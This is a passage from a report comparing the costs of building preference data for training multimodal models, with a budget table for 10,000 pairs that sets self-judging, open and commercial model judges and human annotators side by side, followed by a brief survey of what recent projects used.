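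| Open outside model | Spot checks | None | 384 GPU-hours for RLAIF-V's data | The judge's licence | Similar computing time again |
| Target model | Spot checks | None | 400 GPU-hours for OmniLMM's data | The target model's licence | Similar computing time again |

Self-judging can still leave a developer bound by a model provider's terms. SIMA's judge relies on reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA's training data. A developer who must avoid output from commercial models would have to replace those answers as well as any commercial judge.

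Stored preference pairs cost nothing to reuse, though they go out of date. A reward model also spreads the cost of human labels. LLaVA-RLHF used $3,000 of human preference labels to train a reward model that scored answers to about 72,000 questions, or about four cents per question before computing costs.

### A budget for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 pairs for a 7B model, with two of the model's own responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The budget assumes that:

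- an A100 costs $2 per hour;
- writing a response takes 5.4 seconds, so 20,000 responses take 30 GPU-hours;
- the target model needs 1.8 seconds to compare two responses, or 5 GPU-hours in total;
- training makes three passes at 1.2 seconds per pair, or 10 GPU-hours.

The hourly rate and the times for writing and comparing are illustrative assumptions. The training time follows from the published figures above. The open-judge estimate scales RLAIF-V's 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 prompts down to 240 GPU-hours, which covers writing and judging.

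| Judge | Writing | Judging | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, one comparison per pair | $60 | $10 | $20 | $90 |
| Commercial model at $0.004 per prompt | $60 | $40 | $20 | $120 |
| Commercial model at $0.04 per prompt | $60 | $400 | $20 | $480 |
| Open 34B model, claim by claim | $480 (with judging) | – | $20 | $500 |
| Crowdworkers, one vote at $0.50 | $60 | $5,000 | $20 | $5,080 |
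| Crowdworkers, three votes at $0.50 | $60 | $15,000 | $20 | $15,080 |
| Annotators, 8.5 minutes at $15 an hour | $60 | $21,250 | $20 | $21,330 |

Zhou and colleagues object that outside feedback is expensive, which is true of human annotators but hardly of machine judges. At this scale, replacing a commercial judge with the target model saves between $30 and $390, probably less than the engineering time needed to set up either system would cost. A small improvement in accuracy could easily justify the extra expense. RLAIF-V got its better labels by checking each claim separately, so the cheapest way of judging isn't the most accurate.

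The cost difference grows with each round. Three rounds of fresh pairs would cost $270 with the target model as judge, $1,500 with the open judge and $15,240 with one human vote per pair. Instead of voting on every pair, people could check the self-judge on 256 responses per round, the larger sample size used in the fidelity experiments on text. At 50 cents each, these checks would add $128 per round to the cost of self-rewarding.

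The budget also optimistically assumes that every prompt yields a usable pair. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two text models, started with 60,850 prompts and had each model write four responses to every prompt. After scoring and filtering, the smaller model had 12,204 pairs and the larger one 14,679, or about one pair for every four or five prompts. With a similar yield, writing and judging responses would cost four or five times as much when machines are the judges, and more still if each prompt needed four responses. Human costs would rise less if a machine filtered the pairs before people saw them.

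### What recent projects use

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, cost determined the source of preference data. The developers lacked the resources to collect human preference labels, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, to score the responses. They still had the advantage of training on the models' own responses, but did not rely on the models to judge them.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multimodal model, tested whether the amount of judging could be reduced. An earlier method had a large language model rate text responses on four aspects, and the *Apertus 1.5* developers checked whether one aspect would be enough. Across 60,829 prompts with responses from 30 models, the raw ratings for any two aspects had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Part of this overlap arises because some prompts are easier and some models are better at everything, and the correlations were lower when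 the developers removed those effects.

Possible judges were compared by how often each ranked the better response first in labelled sets. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, this kind of test had not predicted training results.

Open judges may also reduce the need to pay for commercial ones. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the judge a list of criteria written for each prompt. With these criteria, an open Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters came close to GPT-5.4 on a group of preference benchmarks. The developers then used DPO to train the same model on preference data made with the criteria.

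ByteDance combined human ratings with a reward model for Seed1.5-VL, which was more expensive. None of these projects relied on the target model's judgment alone, but they are too few to show what most developers do.
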